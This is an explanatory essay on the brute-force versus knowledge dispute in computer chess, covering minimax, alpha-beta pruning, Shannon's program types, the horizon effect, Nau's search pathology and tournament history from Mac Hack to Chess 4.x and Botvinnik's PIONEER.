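# Brute force versus knowledge in computer chess, and what the dispute predicted about scaling

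## How chess programs work and what the dispute was about

Computer chess became a research subject around 1950, when Alan Turing in England and Claude Shannon in the United States worked out how a machine might choose its moves. For the next half-century, researchers used the game to test what computers could do. Most agreed that a chess program should look ahead through possible sequences of moves and score the positions it reaches, but they disagreed about how to make programs stronger. Some wanted faster machines that could examine more positions, while others wanted programs with more of strong players' knowledge, which would need to examine fewer. In 1997 IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the match could settle only one of the several questions that the dispute had come to involve.

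### Looking ahead

The possible continuations of a chess game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and every new position branches again. Programmers measure depth in ply, where one ply is one move by one side. The branching factor is the number by which each extra ply multiplies the work. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35, so a search that tries them all has a branching factor of about 35.

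A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would play perfectly, since it could work backward from the wins, draws and losses. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why no machine will do this. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities, so a game of 40 moves a side gives about 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also infeasible, because there are about 10^43 positions.

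So the program has to stop early and estimate. The tool for this is an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon offered an example that counts certain features for each side, multiplies White's lead in each feature by a weight, and adds up the results:

f(P) = sum over all features of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

A pawn has a weight of 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king gets 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts 0.5 from its owner's score, and each legal move adds 0.1. Suppose White is a knight ahead but has two isolated pawns to Black's none and five fewer legal moves. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = +1.5, an advantage of a pawn and a half. Shannon called the last two weights rough estimates and thought that any such principle had only statistical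 validity. The formula also fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula counts White as a queen ahead. Shannon therefore wanted to apply it only to quiet positions.

The rule for combining these scores is minimax. White picks the move that leads to the highest score, assuming Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. Here is a tree two ply deep, with three moves for White and three replies to each. The lowest score for each White move comes from Shannon's diagram, and the other six numbers are arbitrary.

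| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +5 | +1 |
| B | −7, +4, +2 | −7 |
| C | +6, −6, +8 | −6 |

Move C could lead to the highest score, but Black would not allow it. White should play A, which guarantees +1. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this at each level, taking the maximum when White is to move and the minimum when Black is.

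### Alpha-beta and the square root

Minimax scores many positions that cannot change its choice, and alpha-beta is the standard method of skipping them. Suppose the program takes the moves above in the order A, B, C. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less whatever the other two replies are worth. White can already get +1 from A, so the program drops B. The first reply to C gives +6, so C could still be better than A, but the second gives −6 and the program drops C as well. It has scored six of the nine positions and chosen the same move, with the same value, as full minimax.

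In deeper trees the program keeps two bounds, alpha and beta, which give the method its name. Alpha is the score White has already secured elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White. The program stops searching a position once further search there cannot change the move chosen at the root. Hart and Edwards (1961) described the method in an early MIT paper, *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm*, using a three-ply tree with three moves at each turn. Their procedure visited 27 of the 40 positions, including 16 of the 27 at the bottom.

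How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. In the small tree, if it tries B, then C, then A, it scores all nine positions. If it starts with A and happens to try Black's best replies first, it scores only five.

There is a neat reason why five is the minimum, and it explains the square root that appears in every account of the method. To establish that a position is worth +1, a program has to show two things. One is that White can get at least +1, which takes a single good move at each of White's turns but a check of every reply at each of Black's. The other is that Black can hold White to +1, which takes a single good reply at each of Black's turns but a check of every move at each of White's. Either way, only half the plies branch. With b moves per position and an even number n of plies, each demonstration needs b^(n/2) end positions. The two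 have one end position in common, the one that best play by both sides would reach, so the total is 2b^(n/2) − 1, where plain minimax needs b^n. For b = 3 and n = 2 that gives five. Edwards and Hart (1963), in *The α-β Heuristic*, drew the case of b = 3 and n = 4, where 17 end positions out of 81 are enough. (Their memos credit the theorem to someone named Levin. The 1961 version has no written proof, only an invitation to see him for one by "hand waving"; Marsland credits the most elegant proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore in 1975.)

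A full search of 8 ply with 35 moves per position has about 2.25 trillion end positions, while alpha-beta needs about 3 million at best. Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, could examine 160,000 positions per second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. At that speed, counting end positions only, the full search takes 163 days and the best-case search takes 19 seconds. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta cuts the effective branching factor from 35 to about 6, so the same effort reaches twice the depth.

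But that is the best case, and random ordering does much worse. Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, proved that in trees with random values at the bottom, the effective branching factor grows in proportion to b/ln b, which is far above the square root of b when b is large. Abramson, in the 1989 survey *Control Strategies for Two-Player Games*, put the average gain at about 25 percent more depth, compared with double the depth in the best case.

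Real chess programs searched trees close to the minimum size. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, collected reports that Belle came within a factor of 2.2 of the minimum and Hitech, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, within 1.5. They also measured three strong programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions searched deeply, the first move tried caused a cut-off more than 90 to 95 percent of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, where most positions are, the rate fell to about 90 percent for chess and checkers and 75 percent for Othello. They argued that the usual minimum was too high, because a program could often get the same cut-off from a different move with a smaller tree beneath it.

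Good move ordering comes partly from chess knowledge, such as trying captures early, but largely from the search itself. Programs search to one ply, then two, then three, and use the best move from each round to start the next. They also keep a table of positions already seen, so they can recognise one reached again by a different order of moves. Plaat and colleagues found that at 9 ply this alone shrank the minimal chess tree by a factor of four. A program can therefore get most of the benefit of alpha-beta with rather little chess knowledge.

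### Type A and Type B

Shannon wrote before anyone had described alpha-beta, and this affected what he thought practical. He divided strategies into two kinds. Type A considers every move to a fixed depth and applies minimax to the results. He judged that it would be slow and weak: three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at one evaluation per microsecond. It would also stop at exactly three moves, even with a king in check or a capture half finished. (Later writers called one family of errors from a fixed stopping point the horizon effect.)

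Shannon's remedy was the Type B program, which used two functions to guide its search. The first, g(P), would test whether a position was quiet, so that the program followed forcing lines until the position settled, always looking at least two moves ahead and never more than about ten. The second, h(P, M), would determine whether a move M was worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks would score high, defensive moves lower and most other moves lower still. The standard would rise with depth, so the program would explore fewer moves from each position as it searched deeper. Shannon had human players in mind, and cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master considered 44 positions in all while choosing a move.

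Hardly anyone objected to the part of Type B that followed captures and checks to a quiet position, and full-width programs came to use it too. The dispute was about the other part, selecting which moves to search. Alpha-beta drops a move only after proving that it cannot affect the result, while a selective program drops a move because it looks unpromising. That is risky in chess, where some of the best moves look terrible. Shannon warned that the screening must not throw out moves that leave a piece open to capture, since these are often very strong.

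His arithmetic was also soon out of date. With 30 moves per position and perfect ordering, alpha-beta can do his three-move search with about 54,000 evaluations, which takes a twentieth of a second at his assumed speed. No program orders its moves perfectly, but even several times as many evaluations would have been fast enough to remove the objection that Type A was too slow to look three moves ahead. The remaining questions were how much deeper Type A could search and how much the extra depth would improve its play.

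### "Brute force" and "knowledge" in practice

Neither label was very exact. Shannon used "brute force" for both Type A and Type B programs, which he thought resembled a beginner with tremendous energy for calculation and no experience. He also sketched another kind of program that would recognise typical situations, such as a pinned piece or a rook tied to its back rank, and use them to suggest moves. Baudet kept the term for plain minimax and treated alpha-beta as an improvement on brute force. In its later and more common sense, brute force means full-width search, in which the program examines every legal move to a set depth, usually with alpha-beta cut-offs and extensions for forcing lines.

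"Knowledge" is information about good chess that a program holds. It can be in the evaluation function, as a term for pawn structure or king safety. It can also be in a stored book of openings, or in the rules that select moves, order them or extend the search. The most ambitious version of the knowledge approach, as the Computer History Museum describes it, tried to make programs recognise patterns and form strategies much as people do. A full-width program with a rich evaluation function also contains plenty of knowledge, but it doesn't use that knowledge to leave moves out of its search.

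Many serious programs therefore combined brute force with chess knowledge. According to Marsland, Cray Blitz, a program for the Cray supercomputers, began as a selective program that discarded some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. When a faster computer became available, its developers switched to full-width search and kept much of the chess knowledge in the evaluation, even though it was slow to compute. More recent programs have moved part of the way back toward selective search. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes a technique called late move reductions, in which the program searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. Shannon also recommended a mixture, concluding that a computer should calculate more than a human does but that "a little selection goes a long way".

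Chess programs could use both speed and knowledge, but they had to trade one against the other because their time was limited. A richer evaluation function takes longer to compute, so the program examines fewer positions. With an effective branching factor of 6, knowledge that makes the program six times slower reduces its search depth by a full ply, and knowledge that makes it twice as slow reduces it by about 0.4 of a ply. At least in principle, the dispute can therefore be tested by measuring whether a given piece of knowledge adds more strength than the lost depth takes away.

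### Measuring strength

To answer that, one needs a scale. Chess has had a good one since Arpad Elo devised his rating system, which converts results between players into numbers. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Take a program rated 2400 that plays an opponent rated 2200. D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a ten-game match the program should score about 7.6 points. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 0.91. One can also run the formula backward. If a new version of a program scores 60 percent against the old one, it is about 70 points stronger.

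The rating formula uses only the difference between players' ratings, so a rating is meaningful only in comparison with those of other players. Regan gives the usual reference points: masters are rated about 2200 or higher, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and only a handful of people have ever passed 2800.

The scale works well, but it has some quirks that matter when programs play one another. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between people and nearly 100,000 between strong programs. The formula ignores the advantage of moving first, which was worth about 35 points to people and 39 to programs. In mismatches between people, the weaker player did somewhat better than predicted, while in those between programs, the stronger one did better than predicted. A rating gap measured between two programs may therefore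 not hold at the same size against human opponents. Equally rated programs drew between 46 and 84 percent of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. Since every draw pulls the score toward one half, an improvement near the top of the scale can look smaller than the same improvement lower down.

### Four claims in one dispute

People who argued about brute force and knowledge were often arguing about different things. The dispute involved at least four claims, and a person could consistently accept some and reject the rest.

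The most public dispute was over which method would first beat the human world champion. Abramson reports that for most of the field's early history, the general feeling was that Type A was easier to program but that expert play would need Type B. A match can settle which method won and when, but it is weak evidence of why, since any machine good enough to challenge a champion will have both fast search and a carefully built evaluation function.

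Whether faster search could beat the world champion was a separate question from whether strength would keep rising with speed. Programs might win the title and then level off, or they might keep improving forever but too slowly to reach the champion in anyone's lifetime. In 1975 the programmer Monroe Newborn wrote, in a passage Abramson quotes, that programs were improving mainly through better hardware, software and programming effort, not through fundamental breakthroughs in method. His observation explains past progress but doesn't establish whether the next ply would add as much strength as the last. Testing that requires controlled experiments, ideally between copies of one program that differ only in depth or speed.

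The dispute was also about the human mind. Regan writes that computer chess was originally meant to give insight into human thought, but became a quest to get the most power from hardware and software. Shannon had argued that, because people generally agree that skilful chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by the word. Neither outcome requires the machine to think as people do, and he said he was not proposing to design the strategy "in our own image". Many who favoured knowledge did want a program that worked like a chess player, so even a complete victory by fast search could fail to achieve their aim.

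Finally, people disagreed about whether the winning method would carry over to other problems. Shannon granted that a chess program was perhaps of no practical importance, but he took up chess because he hoped it would act as a "wedge" into similar, more significant problems, including language translation, circuit design, simplified military decisions and logical deduction. By 1991 Marsland thought that work on chess had forced a reluctant field to accept brute-force methods as an essential component of intelligent systems, and had encouraged the use of search in planning and problem-solving. In 1989 Abramson had been more cautious. He wrote that searching part of a tree and applying minimax seemed practical only for games in which both players see everything and the number of moves is manageable, such as chess, checkers and Othello, while programs for Go, backgammon and poker had needed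 significantly different designs.

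## Theoretical arguments that search would fail or succeed

Early chess programs played too badly for their results to settle much, so people argued from theory about what search could achieve. Many of these arguments began from true premises, but the ones that failed usually also depended on a premise that nobody had checked.

### The size of the tree

Shannon estimated that chess has 10^120 lines of play. The simplest argument against search is that no computer will ever examine more than a tiny fraction of them, so a program that relies on search will play badly.

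The premise is true, but it shows only that search can't produce perfect play. Shannon claimed no more than that, and aimed for a skilful game, perhaps as good as a strong human player's. Search would fail at that too only if skilful play required searching a substantial part of the tree, which turned out to be false. Marsland and Björnsson (1997), in *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, put Deep Blue's capacity at 50 to 100 billion positions per move. Even 100 billion is only one in 10^32 of the roughly 10^43 positions that Shannon thought possible.

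How much a program has to search depends on how good its evaluation function is. Shannon's extreme case was Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is in a lost position. Otherwise, that player can force a win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so whoever moves next loses against correct play. A program that uses this rule plays perfectly by looking one move ahead. Shannon thought that chess probably has no such simple and exact rule, but a better approximate rule should still reduce the search a program needs. The argument from the size of the tree doesn't establish how far better evaluation can make up for less search, or how far more search can make up for worse evaluation.

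### Masters search very little

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made an influential case for selective programs in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). They reasoned that the tree of possible moves is far too large to search blindly, yet people play good chess with slow brains. They concluded that people must use rules of thumb to find the few lines worth examining, and that a program should do the same.

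Their own program, NSS, ran on the Johnniac computer, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. They built it around goals such as keeping the material balance, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. Each goal had a routine that proposed moves to serve it and another that picked continuations to analyse. NSS kept a separate score for each goal, in order of priority, where Shannon's formula would have added everything into one total. It then played the first move that met a set standard, without checking whether a later one was better. (Simon was confident enough about such work to forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.)

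Psychologists had good evidence for the claim about people. De Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. In the example Shannon reproduced, a master examined sixteen lines, from one to nine plies long. De Groot found that masters seldom examined more than about 100 branches and did not search much more than weaker players did, but mostly looked at better moves.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Masters therefore remember real positions by recognising familiar groups of pieces, not because they have unusually good memories in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master has stored some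 50,000 of these patterns.

Masters play strong chess with little search, and they can do so because they know tens of thousands of patterns. Both premises have held up well, but they don't show that a machine must work the same way, because they don't rule out other ways to play good chess. People have to be selective because they can examine only a few dozen positions before moving, but a computer that can examine millions can choose whether to be.

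The case for knowledge also assumed that programmers could get the patterns into a program. Shannon expected this to be hard because, he noted, a person can learn a general principle from one or two examples, while a computer needs an exact description that includes every exception. It was still hard forty years later, when *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a conference panel, described two attempts to get around the problem. Robert Levinson thought it inconceivable that anyone could supply so much detailed knowledge by hand, so his program Morph learned patterns from its own games and searched only one ply. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who worked on Deep Blue's predecessor Deep Thought, reported that chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without significant improvement, and had occasionally made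 it worse. He wanted experts to name the important features, and he wanted to use statistics from master games to set most of the weights.

Selective search was risky even when its rules for choosing moves were fairly good. Suppose a program's filter keeps the crucial move 95 percent of the time, and a winning line depends on six such moves in a row. If the errors are independent, the program keeps all six with probability 0.95^6, or about 74 percent, so it misses about a quarter of these wins. Marsland and Björnsson say that early selective programs often neglected good moves and therefore played poorly. A master's filter is evidently much better than that, but nobody knew how to express it in a program.

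### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, objected to search on different grounds. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he argued that the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search interact to produce unpredictable errors. He called this the horizon effect.

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* explains it with a position from Berliner's doctoral thesis. White has a bishop on a4, and Black's queenside pawns are about to trap it. Any human player can see that the bishop is lost. A program that searches three ply and then counts material, however, finds this line:

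1. White retreats the bishop to b3.
2. Black pushes a pawn to c4, which shuts the bishop in.
3. White's bishop takes the pawn on c4.

The search ends there, with White apparently a pawn ahead. On the fourth ply Black takes the bishop, worth three pawns on Shannon's scale, which leaves White two points behind. The program applied the rules and piece values correctly but stopped searching one ply too early.

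Playing out captures before evaluating, as Shannon recommended, fixes this line. But the same error recurs whenever a program can delay a loss with moves that the opponent has to answer. The lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a program that is about to lose a knight. It can offer a pawn, and the opponent's capture of the pawn pushes the loss of the knight beyond the end of the search. Losing a pawn looks better than losing a knight, so the program gives up the pawn, then does the same on its next move. After three rounds it has lost three pawns and still loses the knight, twice the material it would have lost by giving up the knight at once.

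According to the encyclopedia entry *Horizon effect*, Berliner also described an opposite error. A program may take a gain too early because waiting would put the gain beyond the horizon, even though it would still be available later and might be larger.

He argued that every program with a depth limit makes these errors, and that searching deeper moves the horizon but doesn't remove it. Chess programs had also gained almost no strength relative to human players between 1968 and 1973, which he took as a sign that the usual design was near its limit. He concluded that playing at master level would require a different kind of program, and he outlined one that he thought avoided the effect.

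Berliner was right that depth alone doesn't remove the horizon. Almost twenty years later, Marsland still called the effect an "unresolved defect" of chess programs, in a passage quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki. But the effect could keep programs below master level only if the errors it caused stayed common, and deeper search would make them rarer. A player can often find one or two forcing moves that put off a loss beyond a three-ply search, but finding enough to put it off beyond a twelve-ply search is much harder. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes an endgame in which an old computer threw away a win by sacrificing a pawn to save a knight that it would lose anyway. It adds that later programs are almost impossible to trick this way.

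### When deeper search makes play worse

Almost everyone in the dispute, including Berliner, assumed that a deeper search at least does no harm. Dana Nau, a computer scientist, proved that this is not always true. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, considered trees in which every decision that matters offers m correct moves and n incorrect ones. He assumed that the evaluation function makes errors independently from one position to the next. For almost every pattern of errors, and all but finitely many choices of m and n, he proved that

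probability of a correct move → m/(m + n) as search depth → infinity

This is the same probability as choosing at random. The result applies as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game, where it would find the true outcomes.

In a small example of how this can happen, White must choose between a won position and a lost one, with Black to move in each. In the won position, both of Black's replies leave White winning. In the lost position, one reply wins for Black and the other gives up the win. The evaluation function classifies any position correctly 90 percent of the time, and White picks at random if the two options look equally good.

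If the program evaluates the two positions directly, it chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. Now let it look one ply further and evaluate Black's replies. The won position will look lost if the function misjudges either reply, which happens 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²). The lost position will look won only if the function misjudges Black's winning reply and gets the other one right, which happens 9 percent of the time. Counting ties as half, White's chance of choosing correctly is now

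½ × (1 + 0.81 − 0.09) = 0.86

If the tree continues in the same way, a third ply lowers it to about 83 percent and a fourth to 77. Minimax treats the estimates as if they were exact, and each extra ply adds more errors for it to pass upward. Nau explained that at great depth all the moves tend to receive the same value, so the program can only guess.

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) asked why chess seemed to avoid pathology. He started with a game Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until a single square remains. If it holds a one, the player who moved last wins. The natural evaluation function counts the ones still on the board.

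Nau then changed how the board was set up and kept everything else. He gave every branch of the game tree a random value of +1 or −1, and put a one in a final square only if the values on the path to it added up to more than zero. Two positions that share most of their history therefore tend to be similarly good or bad. For decisions 14 moves from the end of the game, the chance of a correct move came out as follows (he calculated the figures for Pearl's game and estimated the others from 3,200 simulated games):

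| Search depth in ply | Pearl's game | Game with gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.580 | 0.922 |
| 8 | 0.562 | 0.959 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.981 |

In Pearl's game, a program that searches 12 ply plays no better than chance, though searching one more ply would let it play perfectly. In the modified game, which has the same moves and evaluation function, deeper search helps.

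Nau's results count against some readers' suggestion that deeper search does no harm in chess because evaluation functions become more accurate near the end of the game. The function for Pearl's game also becomes much more accurate near the end, yet deeper search still does harm there, and chess programs were notoriously bad at evaluating endgames. Nau thought a more likely reason was that the strength of a chess position changes gradually. If White is a rook ahead, most sensible continuations leave White about a rook ahead, so the evaluations of neighbouring positions tend to agree.

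His theorem is therefore correct, but chess doesn't satisfy its assumptions closely enough for deeper search to fail in general. Deeper search may still fail in parts of the game. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that any game both players can win should have some sections where shallower search is better. Wilson, Parker and Nau reach a similar conclusion in *Error Minimizing Minimax*. Zuckerman and colleagues note that in practice, deeper search has almost always produced stronger programs in chess and checkers. This result depends on the properties of those games, so nobody could have derived it from minimax alone.

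### Depth grows with computing power

The main argument for search accepts that each extra ply multiplies the work, and adds that computers also become faster by multiplication. If a program can examine N positions per move and its effective branching factor is b, it reaches a depth of about

d = log N / log b

Because the search tree grows exponentially with depth, exponential growth in speed gives only a linear increase in depth. If the number of positions searched, N, doubles every T years, the program gains one ply every T × log₂ b years, where b is the effective branching factor. With good alpha-beta cut-offs, b is about 6, so each extra ply requires about 2.6 doublings, or slightly less than four years at one doubling every 18 months. Without alpha-beta, b is about 35 and each ply takes nearly eight years.

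Real machines fit this arithmetic quite well. In 1980, Belle searched 160,000 positions per second, or about 29 million in three minutes, the time allowed for a move. In 1997, Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 billion in the same time. That is 1,700 to 3,500 times as many, or 11 to 12 doublings in 17 years. With a branching factor of 6, this adds a little over four ply. Faster chips account for only part of the increase, since Deep Blue also used several hundred chess processors at once.

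Programmers could lower b as well. Marsland and Björnsson describe a common method called the null move. The program has the player to move pass, then searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the position is still good enough to cause a cut-off, some real move probably would be too, so the program skips the full search. The method relies on the chess knowledge that moving is nearly always better than passing. In some endgames every move makes the player's position worse, so most programs switch the method off there.

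But steadily increasing depth doesn't guarantee a champion. The argument also assumes that each ply adds strength and that the gains don't shrink so fast that the program levels off below the best humans. Nau's work shows that an extra ply doesn't automatically add strength, and Marsland and Björnsson believed that the benefit of each ply diminishes with depth.

### Search in place of knowledge

Supporters of search also argued that extra depth could replace much of what chess players know, because much of that knowledge summarises what happens a few moves later. A fork, for example, is a move that attacks two pieces at once. Suppose a knight gives check and also attacks the queen. The king has to move, and the knight takes the queen. A program with no definition of a fork will find this with a three-ply search, using only the rules and the values of the pieces. It has to look slightly further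 to see whether anything can recapture the knight. The same search also finds pins, discovered attacks and threats that have no name.

Shannon used this fact when he designed his evaluation function. He left out forks, discovered checks and some pins because a program could deal with them better by examining the moves, and he reserved the function for advantages that would outlast the search. As search gets deeper, a program can deal with more of chess by examining moves. According to Nau, the most successful programs of the early 1980s searched as deeply as possible even when this meant using a less accurate evaluation function.

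Marsland and Björnsson report that by 1997 the fastest programs looked five to seven moves ahead for each side in complicated positions. The programs had no concept of long-term planning, of how pieces work together, or of lasting weaknesses. A human could not become a master without these concepts, but deep search partly made up for their absence. It also found tactics and defensive resources that people overlooked, because a full-width search examines unattractive moves too.

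Search can only partly replace knowledge, because finding long-term consequences takes far more computation than finding short-term ones. If a weak pawn will fall in 15 moves, the program needs to search 30 ply to discover this by search alone. With a branching factor of 6, that is about 2 × 10^23 positions, some two trillion times what Deep Blue could examine in a move. The program therefore needs a term for weak pawns in its evaluation function, or it will not count them as a disadvantage.

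### Cost and insight

Those who favoured knowledge could accept all of this and still object to the amount of computation. Deep Blue examined roughly a billion times as many positions per move as a master does. Such inefficient search is workable in chess because alpha-beta cuts the branching factor to a manageable size. The computer scientist John McCarthy, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, made this point when he wrote that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". In a problem with many more options at each step, the same increase in computing power would add much less depth, and a program might need the kind of knowledge that chess programs could do without.

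They could also point to positions that more speed would not solve. Jonathan Schaeffer told the 1991 panel that it was still very easy to set up a position that a computer would not understand even if it ran 1,000 times faster. With a branching factor of 6, a thousandfold speed-up adds slightly less than four ply, so his claim is plausible for any plan that takes much longer than that to pay off. On the same panel, Marsland cited a 1979 game between the programs Duchess and Chaos, which experts still thought beyond brute force. In positions of that type, a player can only make progress by giving something up now for a larger gain much later. Such examples show a limit of search, but not that a machine would meet these positions often enough to lose a match, or that its human opponent would play them correctly.

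The other reply was that winning had never been the only aim. David Wilkins's PARADISE and former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik's PIONEER were meant to find good moves by recognising patterns and forming plans. Faster full-width programs didn't help with that work, and Schaeffer thought they did some harm. He said that because strength followed speed so closely, programmers preferred short projects, such as making a move generator 10 percent faster, to long ones, such as writing a program that learns. By the formula above, a 10 percent increase in speed adds about a twentieth of a ply.

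## Tournament and match results, 1966 to 1997

Theory did not establish how much strength each extra ply would add, and for thirty years most people looked for the answer in competition. The results are observational evidence. Fast machines and rich evaluation functions were not assigned to programs at random, so each game compared two whole systems, including their bugs.

### Mac Hack and the first tournaments

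In 1966 and 1967 a program written by Alan Kotok and other MIT students, and backed by John McCarthy at Stanford, lost a match to one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. Kotok's program searched very selectively, considering the four most promising moves at each of the first two plies, then three, then two, and finally one.

Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer who played chess well, came across printouts from the match. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalls that the play on both sides horrified him. He accepted selective search but thought Kotok's was much too narrow. A program's first ranking of moves is full of errors, and it has a chance to correct them only if it searches several moves instead of just the top-ranked one.

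Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack VI considered 15 moves at each of the first two plies, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth, plus captures. It contained about fifty rules of thumb drawn from his knowledge of chess, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, gives its speed as about 10 positions per second and the size of its five-ply tree as 127,575 lines.

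At that speed, Greenblatt had little choice but to search selectively. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta can search his five-ply tree by scoring 1,079 end positions, which takes just under two minutes. A full-width search to the same depth, with 35 moves per position, must score at least 44,099, which takes more than an hour. In the time available for a tournament move, Mac Hack could search five ply selectively or about three ply at full width.

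In 1967 Greenblatt's program entered a human tournament in Boston, where it drew one game and lost four. Greenblatt put its performance rating, the rating that fits the results of a single event, at about 1200. By its third tournament it was winning most of its games. Jonathan Schaeffer's history of the period for ChessBase quotes Greenblatt as saying that its official rating was 1523 and its best performance rating was 1820. Other accounts of its rating differ, with the museum giving 1400 and Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, giving about 1600.

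Greenblatt stayed out of tournaments between computers. He thought programs had so many bugs that a single bad move could ruin a whole year's result, and he called such events "just random noise" until the standard of play rose. The first one, in New York in 1970, gave his view some support, because bugs made Tony Marsland's program play the worst possible eighth and ninth moves in its first game.

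The favourite was J. Biit, by Hans Berliner, the first strong player to write a chess program. It ran on Columbia University's IBM 360/91, a more powerful computer than its main rival had. Despite these advantages, J. Biit lost to Chess 3.0, which the students David Slate, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen had written at Northwestern University. One game isn't enough to show that Berliner's expertise was useless, particularly since Slate, though weaker than Berliner, was also a good player with a rating of 2050.

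### The switch to full-width search

Chess 3.0 and its successors, which were Type B programs, won all nine of their games in the American championships of 1970 to 1972. In 1973 Slate and Atkin discarded the program and wrote Chess 4.0, which searched every move.

Their reasons were partly practical. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, their early design decisions kept causing problems, and the code had become almost impossible to maintain. They considered last year's chess program useless and wanted to test something new at the next tournament. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, adds that full-width search let them use the speed and capacity of newer computers and simplified the program, which no longer needed a routine for choosing which moves to search.

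The early results hardly proved them right. Chess 4.0 won the 1973 championship with three wins and a draw. In January 1974 it tied for third in a tournament with 50 people, with a performance rating of 1736, below Mac Hack's best. Later that year it lost the American title to Ribbit, a Canadian program.

Chess 4.0 came second in the first World Computer Chess Championship, in Stockholm. Kaissa won. Its Moscow team included people who had written the program that beat Kotok's. Friedel (2020), who later met two of Kaissa's programmers, describes it as a traditional brute-force program. Full-width programs therefore took the first two places. But Chess 4.0 had lost to the program Chaos, which Kaissa beat, and Kaissa and Chess 4.0 drew an exhibition game. With so few games, a different pairing could easily have changed the order.

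In 1976, Chess 4.5 ran on a more powerful Control Data computer and won all five of its games in the Class B section of a California tournament, against people rated between 1693 and 1784. The result surprised Slate and Atkin as much as anyone. Chess 4.6 won the second world championship in 1977, and by 1979 the program's rating had passed 2000.

Participants explain this rise differently. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes a program that rose steadily as it moved from one generation of hardware to the next. Newborn, quoted by Schaeffer, credits iterative deepening (searching to one ply, then two, then three) with taking programs from a weak Class A level (1800 to 2000) to almost master level within a year or two. The ratings suggest a slower climb, but they can't separate the two explanations, because the program's developers kept improving the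 code while they moved it to faster machines.

### Programs that tried to think like players

Berliner's next program, CAPS-II, could reason about cause and effect. If a line turned out badly, it identified the move responsible and used that to narrow the rest of the search. He acknowledged that it didn't play well but believed it could do certain things that existing programs could never be extended to do.

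Mikhail Botvinnik, the former world champion, began work on a more ambitious program, PIONEER, around 1970. Reznitsky and Chudakoff, two members of the project, describe it as an attempt to score positions, order moves and cut off lines the way masters do. The program grouped pieces into chains, each with a goal and the paths its pieces could take to reach it, and searched only moves that served those goals. Its search trees were meant to be extremely narrow and very deep. The organisers of the 1977 world championship invited PIONEER to play, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki it was never complete enough to play a public game under tournament conditions.

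Friedel visited Botvinnik's team in 1982 with Ken Thompson, one of the builders of Belle. The team couldn't show them a computer or a program, but explained very persuasively how their method would find a famous bishop sacrifice that Botvinnik had played in 1938. Thompson then asked about a queen sacrifice from a 1913 game by Alexander Alekhine, and Friedel quietly took a white pawn off the board, which made the sacrifice a losing move. Botvinnik noticed, but his programmers, working through the position with pencil and paper, concluded that PIONEER would definitely play the sacrifice in under two minutes.

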